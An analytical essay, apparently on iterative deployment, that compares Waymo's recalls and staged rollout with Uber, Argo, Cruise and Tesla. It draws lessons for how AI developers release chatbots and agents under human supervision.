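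The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

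The car stopped correctly, then acted on a wrong answer from a person. The November update could not have prevented this, because the car's software had not determined that it was blocking the bus. So Waymo may have fixed the fault it had identified and still had cars passing school buses for other reasons.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four before the Waymo and one after it. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the company didn't include that comparison in its filing.

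Outsiders could count some of these cases without Waymo's help because Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally. By early January, the city's school district knew of 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Without these cameras, probably nobody outside the company would have had a count, because faults that don't lead to a collision are easy to miss.

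On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, and it will try to find out what caused them (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but whether this means the fix failed depends on how many there were. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the date of the query, the period after the fix included roughly 36 weeks of school. Suppose there were 12 incidents before the fix and 18 after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.5, even though the fleet was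 growing. If there were 60 afterwards, the rate would have risen to 1.7. NHTSA has not disclosed its total, as Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. The first known case, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. Schools also close for much of the summer. Still, if the buses' cameras kept running and the police kept issuing tickets as before, several months without a citation would suggest that Waymo's later changes helped.

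Waymo appears to have said it had fixed the problem before it knew whether its cars would stop passing school buses. It could have kept them away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day until it knew the fix worked.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars in the spring of 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The company narrowed its operational design domain the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA marked the permanent remedy as "Not Supplied" and required Waymo to describe one in an amended report.

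Freeway construction zones have been much harder to deal with. Waymo has made changes three times to keep its cars out of them, but some cars have entered them again each time.

Waymo made the first set of changes after the six incidents in Phoenix in April. Those incidents involved road closures that crews had planned in advance, so a company could look them up and add them to its maps. The changes did not prevent the Bay Area incidents of 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the seven cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

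After the June recall, Waymo was more careful about returning to freeways. Some freeway driving resumed that month, but public freeway rides did not return until late July. Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo began in Phoenix and planned to add Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area later. After the eight incidents of October and early November, Waymo released another update, and the three incidents near Burlingame followed within days.

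The June software also improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, according to NHTSA's copy of the filing. The Waymo that tried to overtake police on 10 November met them at a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way, according to Rivers.

When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban the next day, a spokesperson said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country a week later, on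 18 November. Waymo filed the new freeway recall on 19 November.

In California the restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). This is a significant change from June, when Waymo itself judged that its repair was good enough for the cars to return, and was wrong.

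When one driverless car makes a mistake, every car with the same software can repeat it until engineers understand the mistake and send out a correction. The second Waymo hit the towed pickup minutes after the first, five cars entered closures in Phoenix on a single day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on a single day in May.

### Waymo's defence of its recalls

Waymo calls the two November recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That view has considerable merit. Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet after two minor collisions with a pickup. A person who hit that pickup might have learned to watch for badly towed vehicles, but other drivers would not have. A company that rarely issues recalls might have safer cars, or it might not be looking very hard for faults.

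The recall over manual traffic control is the best example of an incident leading to a fix. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view and the car had a collision. Waymo had already updated its software when it filed the recall two weeks later, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The fix is only a month old, so it is too early to know whether it will last. As with the school bus problem, cars stopped correctly but then failed to stay stopped.

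A second recall for the same fault is harder to defend in this way. It shows that Waymo can still detect the problem and withdraw its cars, which matters, but also that the previous repair didn't work and that the company's tests didn't reveal this.

Waymo also points out that nobody reported a collision or injury in any of the autumn's closed-lane incidents. This is some evidence of safety, since its cars detect people and obstacles even when they misread the cones. But there were only eleven incidents. If each had carried a 20% chance of injuring someone, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no injuries in all eleven (0.8¹¹). The record therefore rules out only a very high risk. In its June filing, Waymo itself wrote that driving at speed through a construction zone makes collisions more likely.

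Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not address the DMV's concern either. That comparison excludes freeways, so it would not reflect cars driving through freeway closures. Waymo may well be safer than human drivers on freeways too, but it would need a separate comparison to show this.

Part of the difficulty with Waymo's repeated freeway failures is that they were too infrequent to show quickly whether an update had worked. Between 11 April and 18 May, its cars entered closures on three days, or about once every 13 days. If an update had changed nothing, the chance of going 38 days without another incident would have been about 5%, by the same formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. So Waymo needed more than five weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident to be reasonably sure that the update had helped at all. To be as sure that the update had cut the rate of incidents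 to a tenth, it needed more than a year of such driving. Waymo began returning passengers to freeways about a month after the last car got the June software.

Instead of waiting a year to see whether a repair worked, Waymo can simulate thousands of closures or send cars past real ones with a specialist ready to take the wheel. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a repair works, because the school bus update also passed Waymo's validation before release. Specialists are now driving on freeways again, so Waymo can collect some of the missing evidence without sending driverless cars towards road crews.

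## Whether Waymo is a selected success

Even if all of Waymo's repairs had lasted, one company's record couldn't show that gradual deployment makes a technology safe. Other companies also put self-driving cars on public roads in stages, and some of them did badly. Judging gradual deployment only by the companies that succeeded with it would be survivorship bias.

Suppose 60 companies try the same method, and each has a 5% chance of success whatever it does. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Anyone who studied only a successful company would probably credit the method, even though it had no effect.

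Waymo's crash rate is too far below the human benchmark for luck to explain, even for the luckiest of 60 companies. But because of the selection bias, we can't conclude from the low rate that gradual deployment made the cars safe.

### Who else tried

California's road-testing permits provide a useful list of candidates. Permit holders filed 63 annual reports on their test driving for 2020, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021). By March 2025, the California DMV (2025) listed 30 companies permitted to test with a safety driver. Only 11 companies did so on public roads in 2024, according to Kowatek's *Autonomous vehicle testing in California dropped 50%. Here's why* (2025).

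Only three companies had permits to deploy their vehicles commercially. Mercedes-Benz could use its system on certain freeways during the day at up to 40 mph, and Nuro could run its vehicles at up to 35 mph in fair weather. Waymo could operate at any hour, at any speed and in any weather.

Not every company that dropped off the list counts as a failure of gradual deployment. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm also hold test permits, and a chipmaker can stop testing without having failed at running taxis. It is better to compare Waymo with three companies that set out to run driverless services and then stopped.

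| Company | Serious safety failure | How it ended | Reason its owners gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Sold, December 2020 | Pandemic losses and a quicker path to profit |
| Argo AI | None cited in the decision to close | Closed, October 2022 | Profit too far away |
| Cruise | Dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 | Lost its robotaxi funding, December 2024 | Time, cost and competition |

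Argo AI, backed mainly by Ford and Volkswagen, carried passengers for Lyft and groceries for Walmart in Miami and Austin. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4 driving and that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale (Wessling, 2022, *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*). Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and turned to driver assistance, and its decision led Volkswagen to leave as well (Fortune, 2022). Argo's closure is not evidence that its cars were either safe or unsafe.

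### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's plan for the test was fairly cautious. The car was following an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 300 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed the system to leave hard braking to the operator when braking could soften a crash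 but not prevent it. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether they were watching the road, although it had the means to. Google's team had learned years earlier how easily people's attention lapses, but that lesson evidently didn't protect Uber's customers or the people near its cars.

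Uber did learn from the crash. It put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on. The NTSB thought these changes reduced the risk. But Uber had itself removed the second operator and turned off Volvo's systems before the crash, so it didn't need a fatal crash to learn about those two protections.

A prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

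### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo won approval to run paid driverless taxis there at all hours. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* called them the two leading self-driving firms. That August, someone looking for a successful example of gradual deployment could reasonably have chosen Cruise.

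On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

A law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) made public found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play a video rather than describe the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Senior executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for a collision that a human driver had started.

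The California DMV (2023) gives a less forgiving account in its suspension order. It says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October both because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

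The law firm found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding is hard to reconcile with what Cruise admitted in November 2024. Cruise's written report to NHTSA and a follow-up ten days after the crash had both left out the dragging. Cruise accepted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

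Cruise's pedestrian injury rate would not have given anyone warning of trouble. By the company's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.7 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's human benchmark. Cruise lost its permits because of how the car behaved after a collision and how the company behaved after that, neither of which a crash rate measures.

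In this case, the car recorded everything, but the people who had the recording failed to report what it showed. Learning from deployment therefore depends on developers reporting failures candidly as well as on AI systems not concealing them.

### Whether safety decided who survived

Narayanan and Kapoor think better safety helped cause commercial success among these companies. The best evidence is Cruise, which lost its permits 22 days after the crash. But GM kept funding Cruise for another 14 months, and Cruise was resuming operations when GM stopped, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

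GM said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money it would take to expand and the growing competition (quoted in Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). It had already spent more than $10 billion (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*) and expected the decision to save over $1 billion a year (S&P Global, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*). The crash probably made these problems worse, since Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road.

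The link is weaker for Uber, which kept its self-driving unit for 33 months after Herzberg's death. Uber sold the unit after the pandemic cut its revenue, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber, hard hit by pandemic, sells its robot vehicle division*. And Argo closed without a safety scandal.

Waymo may have survived more because of Alphabet's money and patience than because of its safety record. It raised $5.6 billion in November 2024, a month before GM withdrew from the robotaxi business. Alphabet's patience may also have made the cars safer, because a company that doesn't need revenue soon can keep safety drivers for longer and put off difficult roads. If so, the safest company would tend to last even if customers and regulators ignored safety.

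Money can't be the whole explanation, because Cruise and Argo also had rich backers. Part of the difference is how long the backers were willing to lose money. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of safety from the effect of backers' patience with much confidence, and no rival published enough mileage for a proper comparison of crash rates. At most, these cases show that a serious failure can take a company off the road quickly, and that a good safety record won't save a company whose owner no longer wants to fund it.

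### Failed method or working system

Uber and Cruise both started small and still hurt people, so gradual deployment doesn't produce safety by itself. Cruise had warnings before October 2023. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a crash in March 2023 in which a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cummings argues that without enough regulation, companies will cut corners to get to market.

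Deployment gave Uber and Cruise information about their weaknesses, as it did Waymo. How they used it depended on their managers and on the protections they had in place when something went wrong. An AI developer could copy Waymo's staged rollout without copying its management or protections.

A more favourable interpretation is that the system as a whole worked. Two companies with poor safety practices left the business, the harm stayed local and a safer company kept operating. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give some of the credit to light regulation by several agencies, backed by the constant threat of losing a licence. Cruise's case fits this account well. Having several agencies involved also helped, because one of them told the DMV what Cruise hadn't.

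Uber fits it badly. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests when Herzberg died, and the NTSB found that it still hadn't created one 20 months later. Uber also didn't really disappear. The self-driving company Aurora took over the staff and technology of Uber's self-driving division, and Uber invested $400 million for a 26% stake in Aurora, according to The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation*. In 2026 Uber is returning to robotaxis with Nuro as a partner, so its exit from the market wasn't permanent. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, points out that Nuro's test cars averaged 646 miles between interventions by a safety driver in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before, though harder test routes could account for some of that drop.

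### What this would require of AI

Careless AI developers would be weeded out in the same way only if the penalty for a harm fell on the developer that caused it. With robotaxis, it mostly did. On the day of Cruise's suspension, San Francisco's city attorney repeated a call for the state to reverse the unlimited expansion of all robotaxis (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023), but Waymo kept operating. Test driving in California fell by half the following year, partly because Cruise had stopped and partly because Waymo was moving from testing to commercial service. A year later, it was back above 9 million miles (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

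Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash that badly limited its use in many countries. A serious AI accident could likewise lead governments to restrict careful developers along with the careless one that caused it. That could be an overreaction, depending on whether the other developers were using the same methods.

Someone also has to be able to stop the product. The DMV could order Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads with immediate effect. A regulator could order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

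The most demanding condition is that a careless developer's failure harms few people. Then more competitors mean more chances that somebody gets the technology right, and the public can use the best result. But if one failure could harm everyone, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Even if 19 of them were as careful as Waymo, a failure by the other one would harm their customers too.

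## Tesla's public beta and Waymo's gated rollout

Uber, Argo and Cruise developed their cars in broadly the same way as Waymo, testing them in a few cities with employees at the wheel. Tesla sold unfinished driving software to its customers and relied on them to catch the software's mistakes. People who recommend iterative deployment for AI need to specify which of these methods they mean.

Tesla's older system, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns, junctions and city streets. Tesla gave a test (beta) version of FSD to a small group of owners in October 2020, and by the end of 2022 any buyer in North America could use it. Now called FSD (Supervised), it is still a Level 2 system, so the driver must always watch the road. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than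 a year earlier, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article for the Chinese company Tencent.

Waymo let only trained specialists supervise its cars, kept the cars to small areas, and removed the specialists after an internal review. Members of the public took part later, as passengers.

### How the data come back

Customers' cars send video to Tesla, where employees label road markings and other features. Former labellers told Reuters they had watched Teslas hit a concrete wall, fail to avoid a construction zone and nearly strike children, according to a June letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026). So Tesla can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

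Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely received automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device went off, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes. The car also needed a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's automatic data had missed. Most other makers of driver-assistance systems had weaker crash reporting, since they relied mainly on customers to report crashes.

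Waymo can examine any of its cars after an incident, and it uses the cars' recordings to build simulations. In a simple replay of a near miss, the other vehicles move exactly as they originally did, even if the new software brakes earlier. Waymo considers this inadequate and uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to its car.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. Waymo told Axios that its models' perception is far better with all three. Tesla collects much more data overall, but each Waymo car records more of its surroundings.

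### Recalls and investigations

NHTSA has been looking into Tesla's driving software for years. These are the main recalls and inquiries since 2023.

| Date | Subject | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Recall of FSD Beta over traffic violations | 362,758 |
| December 2023 | Recall of Autopilot over weak controls on driver attention | All Teslas with Autopilot |
| October 2024 | Investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million |
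| October 2025 | Investigation of FSD running red lights and entering the wrong lane | 2.9 million |
| September 2026 | Audit of the Cybercab's safety certification | About 1,000 |
| October 2026 | Petition alleging that robotaxis speed in school zones | About 1,000 |

Tesla can act quickly. On 25 January 2023, NHTSA raised concerns about how FSD Beta handled four situations, including late yellow lights and turn-only lanes. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis and knew of no injuries, but it decided on a recall 13 days later and expected to send out new software within weeks, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023).

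Similar behaviour turned up again on a larger scale. By October 2025, NHTSA had identified 58 incidents in which FSD allegedly broke traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some of the reports described cars going straight from a turn-only lane, a behaviour the 2023 update was supposed to improve. The cause may have been different this time, because Tesla had changed the software substantially since then. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

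The inquiry into poor visibility reflects less well on Tesla. In 2021 Tesla began dropping radar and introduced software to detect when its cameras couldn't see well. In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improvement the next day, seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes NHTSA had found. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report such crashes.

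In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had sent out the improvement or which cars had it. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the agency planned to find out. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's title proves very little, but the crashes fit Waymo's argument for having more than one kind of sensor.

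### The driver as the safeguard

Tesla's method depends on drivers noticing the software's mistakes in time. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and in 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard for 109 of these 211 crashes. The driver would have had five seconds or more in 59 cases, and at least ten seconds in 19. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

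These drivers had passed Tesla's own checks on whether they were engaged. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and linked that gap to at least 13 fatal crashes. After talks with the agency, Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings.

Sharing the driving also created a new kind of mistake. In another 111 crashes, the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident while the car kept controlling its own speed, and the car drifted out of its lane with nobody steering.

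NHTSA's sample included only crashes, however, and left out cases where the driver saw the hazard and braked in time. The figures therefore show how supervision fails but not how often. FSD drivers may prevent thousands of crashes for each one they fail to prevent. But some errors leave them little chance to intervene, as in cases from NHTSA's 2025 inquiry where FSD moved into an oncoming lane with almost no warning.

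Waymo's specialists can lose concentration too, as Uber's operator did before the death of Elaine Herzberg. But their employer can train them, limit their shifts and watch them at work, while Tesla can do much less about a customer driving home tired. Once Waymo removes the specialist, its software has to handle an emergency by itself.

### Who bears the risk

Both methods put customers and the people around them at physical risk. A Tesla owner has at least chosen to use the software, but Phillip Eastman, a school board member, had made no such choice when a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed him. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's data recorded the car's driver assistance as engaged. Pedestrians in San Francisco haven't agreed to share the street with Waymo's cars either.

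The larger difference is who takes the blame. NHTSA holds that someone using FSD "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle." In July 2026, authorities in Texas charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car ran into a house and killed a woman (Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). The NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Blaming the driver seems fair in that case, but much less fair when the software swerves and leaves the driver only a second to react.

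Tesla can still be held liable. Accardi, in *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*, mentions a $329 million jury verdict against it, though Tesla was liable for only part of that total. Waymo has no driver to share the blame with, so it is responsible for every crash its software causes. This gives it a stronger financial reason than Tesla has to wait until the software is ready.

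### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla launched a robotaxi service without drivers in Austin in June 2025. Although it had collected data from its customers' cars for years, it also started with a small area and an employee in the passenger seat.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla plans to add cars and locations gradually, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. In October, the agency began to assess a petition about speeding in active school zones, which was submitted with three videos (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

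In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles without human supervision, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total was nearly 2 million by the end of September, 15 months after the Austin launch. Waymo took about three and a half years to reach 1 million after its first driverless rides for the early group in Phoenix. Tesla had the advantage of starting with much better AI.

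Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. But four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that reportedly injured someone happened in higher-speed tests with a driver, as Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports.

### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

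Because drivers catch many of the software's errors, two systems can have the same crash rate under supervision even if one would be far more dangerous without it. Suppose that every 1,000 miles, one company's software makes an error that would cause a crash if the driver didn't catch it, and drivers catch 999 in 1,000 of these errors. Another company's software makes such an error every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have come to trust it and catch only nine in ten. Both companies record one crash per million miles. With nobody at the wheel, the first company's cars would crash 100 times as often as the second's.

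The senators' letter lists other problems with Tesla's published comparisons with human drivers. Tesla compared crashes in its own fleet that set off an airbag with national figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. It compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older. It also counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, because a driver may grab the wheel just before a crash that the software caused. Tesla acknowledges that some of its assumptions could make the national average too high or too low, but it considers the improvement in safety substantial.

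Outsiders can't easily redo the calculation. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage with their crashes, and the letter says Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) had this problem with redacted federal records.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance and an airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026. Its growth figures imply about 350 in the same months of 2025, and crashes grew much faster than subscriptions. The software may have gotten worse, but people may also be using it more, and a growing share of its miles are in cities, where driving is harder.

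The best comparison available is between Tesla's driverless miles and Waymo's. At Waymo's Austin rate of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would have had about one injury crash in 2 million miles. At Austin's human benchmark of 3.25, it would have had six or seven. If Tesla had none, that would be strong evidence that it was beating human drivers, because the chance of none at the human rate is about 0.2%. It would not show that Tesla was as safe as Waymo, because even at twice Waymo's rate there would be a 12% chance of no injury crashes.

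By the same calculation, human drivers would have about a 29% chance of going 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so Tesla's announcement in July meant little.

The Cybercab reports don't show that Tesla's total is zero, because its robotaxi fleet also includes Model Ys. Tesla's taxis may also drive on easier streets than those in Waymo's benchmark, and their miles may not all have been driverless in the same sense. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports. Jang points out that a remote operator may be actively driving the car, which is arguably human driving.

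### The case for Tesla's method

Tesla's greatest advantage is the amount and variety of driving it can learn from. In Europe alone, just over 100,000 people in nine countries have driven about 100 million miles with FSD, more than a third of the rider-only miles in Waymo's safety analysis.

Tesla's customers probably also meet rare situations far more often than Waymo's fleet does. If each of FSD's 1.74 million subscribers used it for 20 miles a day, they would meet a situation that occurs once in 5 million miles about seven times a day. Waymo's fleet, at about 200 million miles a year, would meet it once every nine days. Tesla's customers also drive in snow, on rural roads and through odd local junctions without Tesla having to open a service there.

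Tesla also gathers these miles cheaply, because its customers buy the car, pay for the software and supervise it for free, so it doesn't have to pay safety drivers. Many customers presumably like the product, and a supervised system can be useful years before a driverless one is ready. If drivers catch nearly all the errors, Tesla's method could produce more learning per injury than Waymo's, but Tesla hasn't published the data needed to check this.

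### Which method AI companies use

Releasing a chatbot to everyone is closer to Tesla's method. The developer knows the model makes mistakes, tells people to check its answers and improves it partly by studying how they use it. A preview for selected testers is closer to Waymo's. Many AI developers use both methods, since their own staff and outside specialists test a model before the public gets it.

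Checking a chatbot's answer is easier than supervising a car in one respect, because the user has minutes or hours to do it. But a chatbot's user often can't tell that an answer is wrong, whereas any driver can recognise a red light. A wrong answer can also harm other people, such as a patient whose doctor relies on an incorrect summary.

AI agents resemble FSD even more closely. An agent may ask its user to approve each command that changes files or sends a message. After approving 200 harmless requests, the user may well approve the next without reading it. Tesla drivers have satisfied the car's attention checks and still failed to brake, so a click on "approve" is weak evidence that the user was paying attention. A developer could measure users' attention by having the agent propose harmless mistakes in a test and counting how many of the mistakes users catch.

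A model may have an excellent record because it rarely makes serious mistakes or because its users keep correcting them. An AI developer would need to know which is true before letting an agent work unsupervised, because that would be safe only in the first case.

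## Whether Waymo's gradualism was chosen or imposed

Federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so neither Tesla nor Waymo needed a federal licence to put its driving software on the road. State law could still have forced Waymo to go slowly, because some states require permits for cars with no driver but not for driver assistance like Tesla's.

### California's permits

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing companies, decides whether the car may carry passengers. A company can offer free rides under a CPUC pilot permit but needs a CPUC deployment permit to charge fares.

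Waymo received the DMV's first driverless testing permit in October 2018, for part of Silicon Valley. In February 2022 the CPUC let Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver. That November it let Waymo give the public free driverless rides, and in August 2023 it let Waymo charge for them, almost five years after the DMV permit.

The permits don't explain most of that time, because Cruise went through the same process faster. The CPUC let Cruise charge for driverless rides in June 2022, 14 months before Waymo, although only at night and in part of San Francisco. Regulators did delay Waymo near the end, but by eight months at most. Waymo applied for its last permit in December 2022, and the CPUC postponed the vote twice the next summer while city officials complained about stalled robotaxis blocking fire engines.

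San Francisco could object to driverless services but could not veto them. Zvi Mowshowitz considers the lack of a city veto essential, and writes that these services got started in California and Texas because the states overrode their cities.

### Arizona, Texas and Georgia

If regulation had set Waymo's pace, the company should have grown fastest where states asked for least.

| State | Requirement for driverless cars | Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone | Rider-only miles by June 2026 |
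|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A written statement that the cars met certain conditions | October 2020 | 92.1 million |
| California | Permits from two agencies | June 2024 | 149.5 million |
| Texas | No permit until 2026 | March 2025 | 21.1 million |
| Georgia | No permit | June 2025 | 8.6 million |

Arizona fits this prediction, since Waymo opened in Phoenix more than three and a half years before San Francisco, but Texas doesn't. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars without a permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules, and Waymo already knew Austin from Steve Mahan's ride in 2015. Yet Waymo opened in Austin eight months after San Francisco. California, the strictest of the four states, accounts for 55% of the miles.

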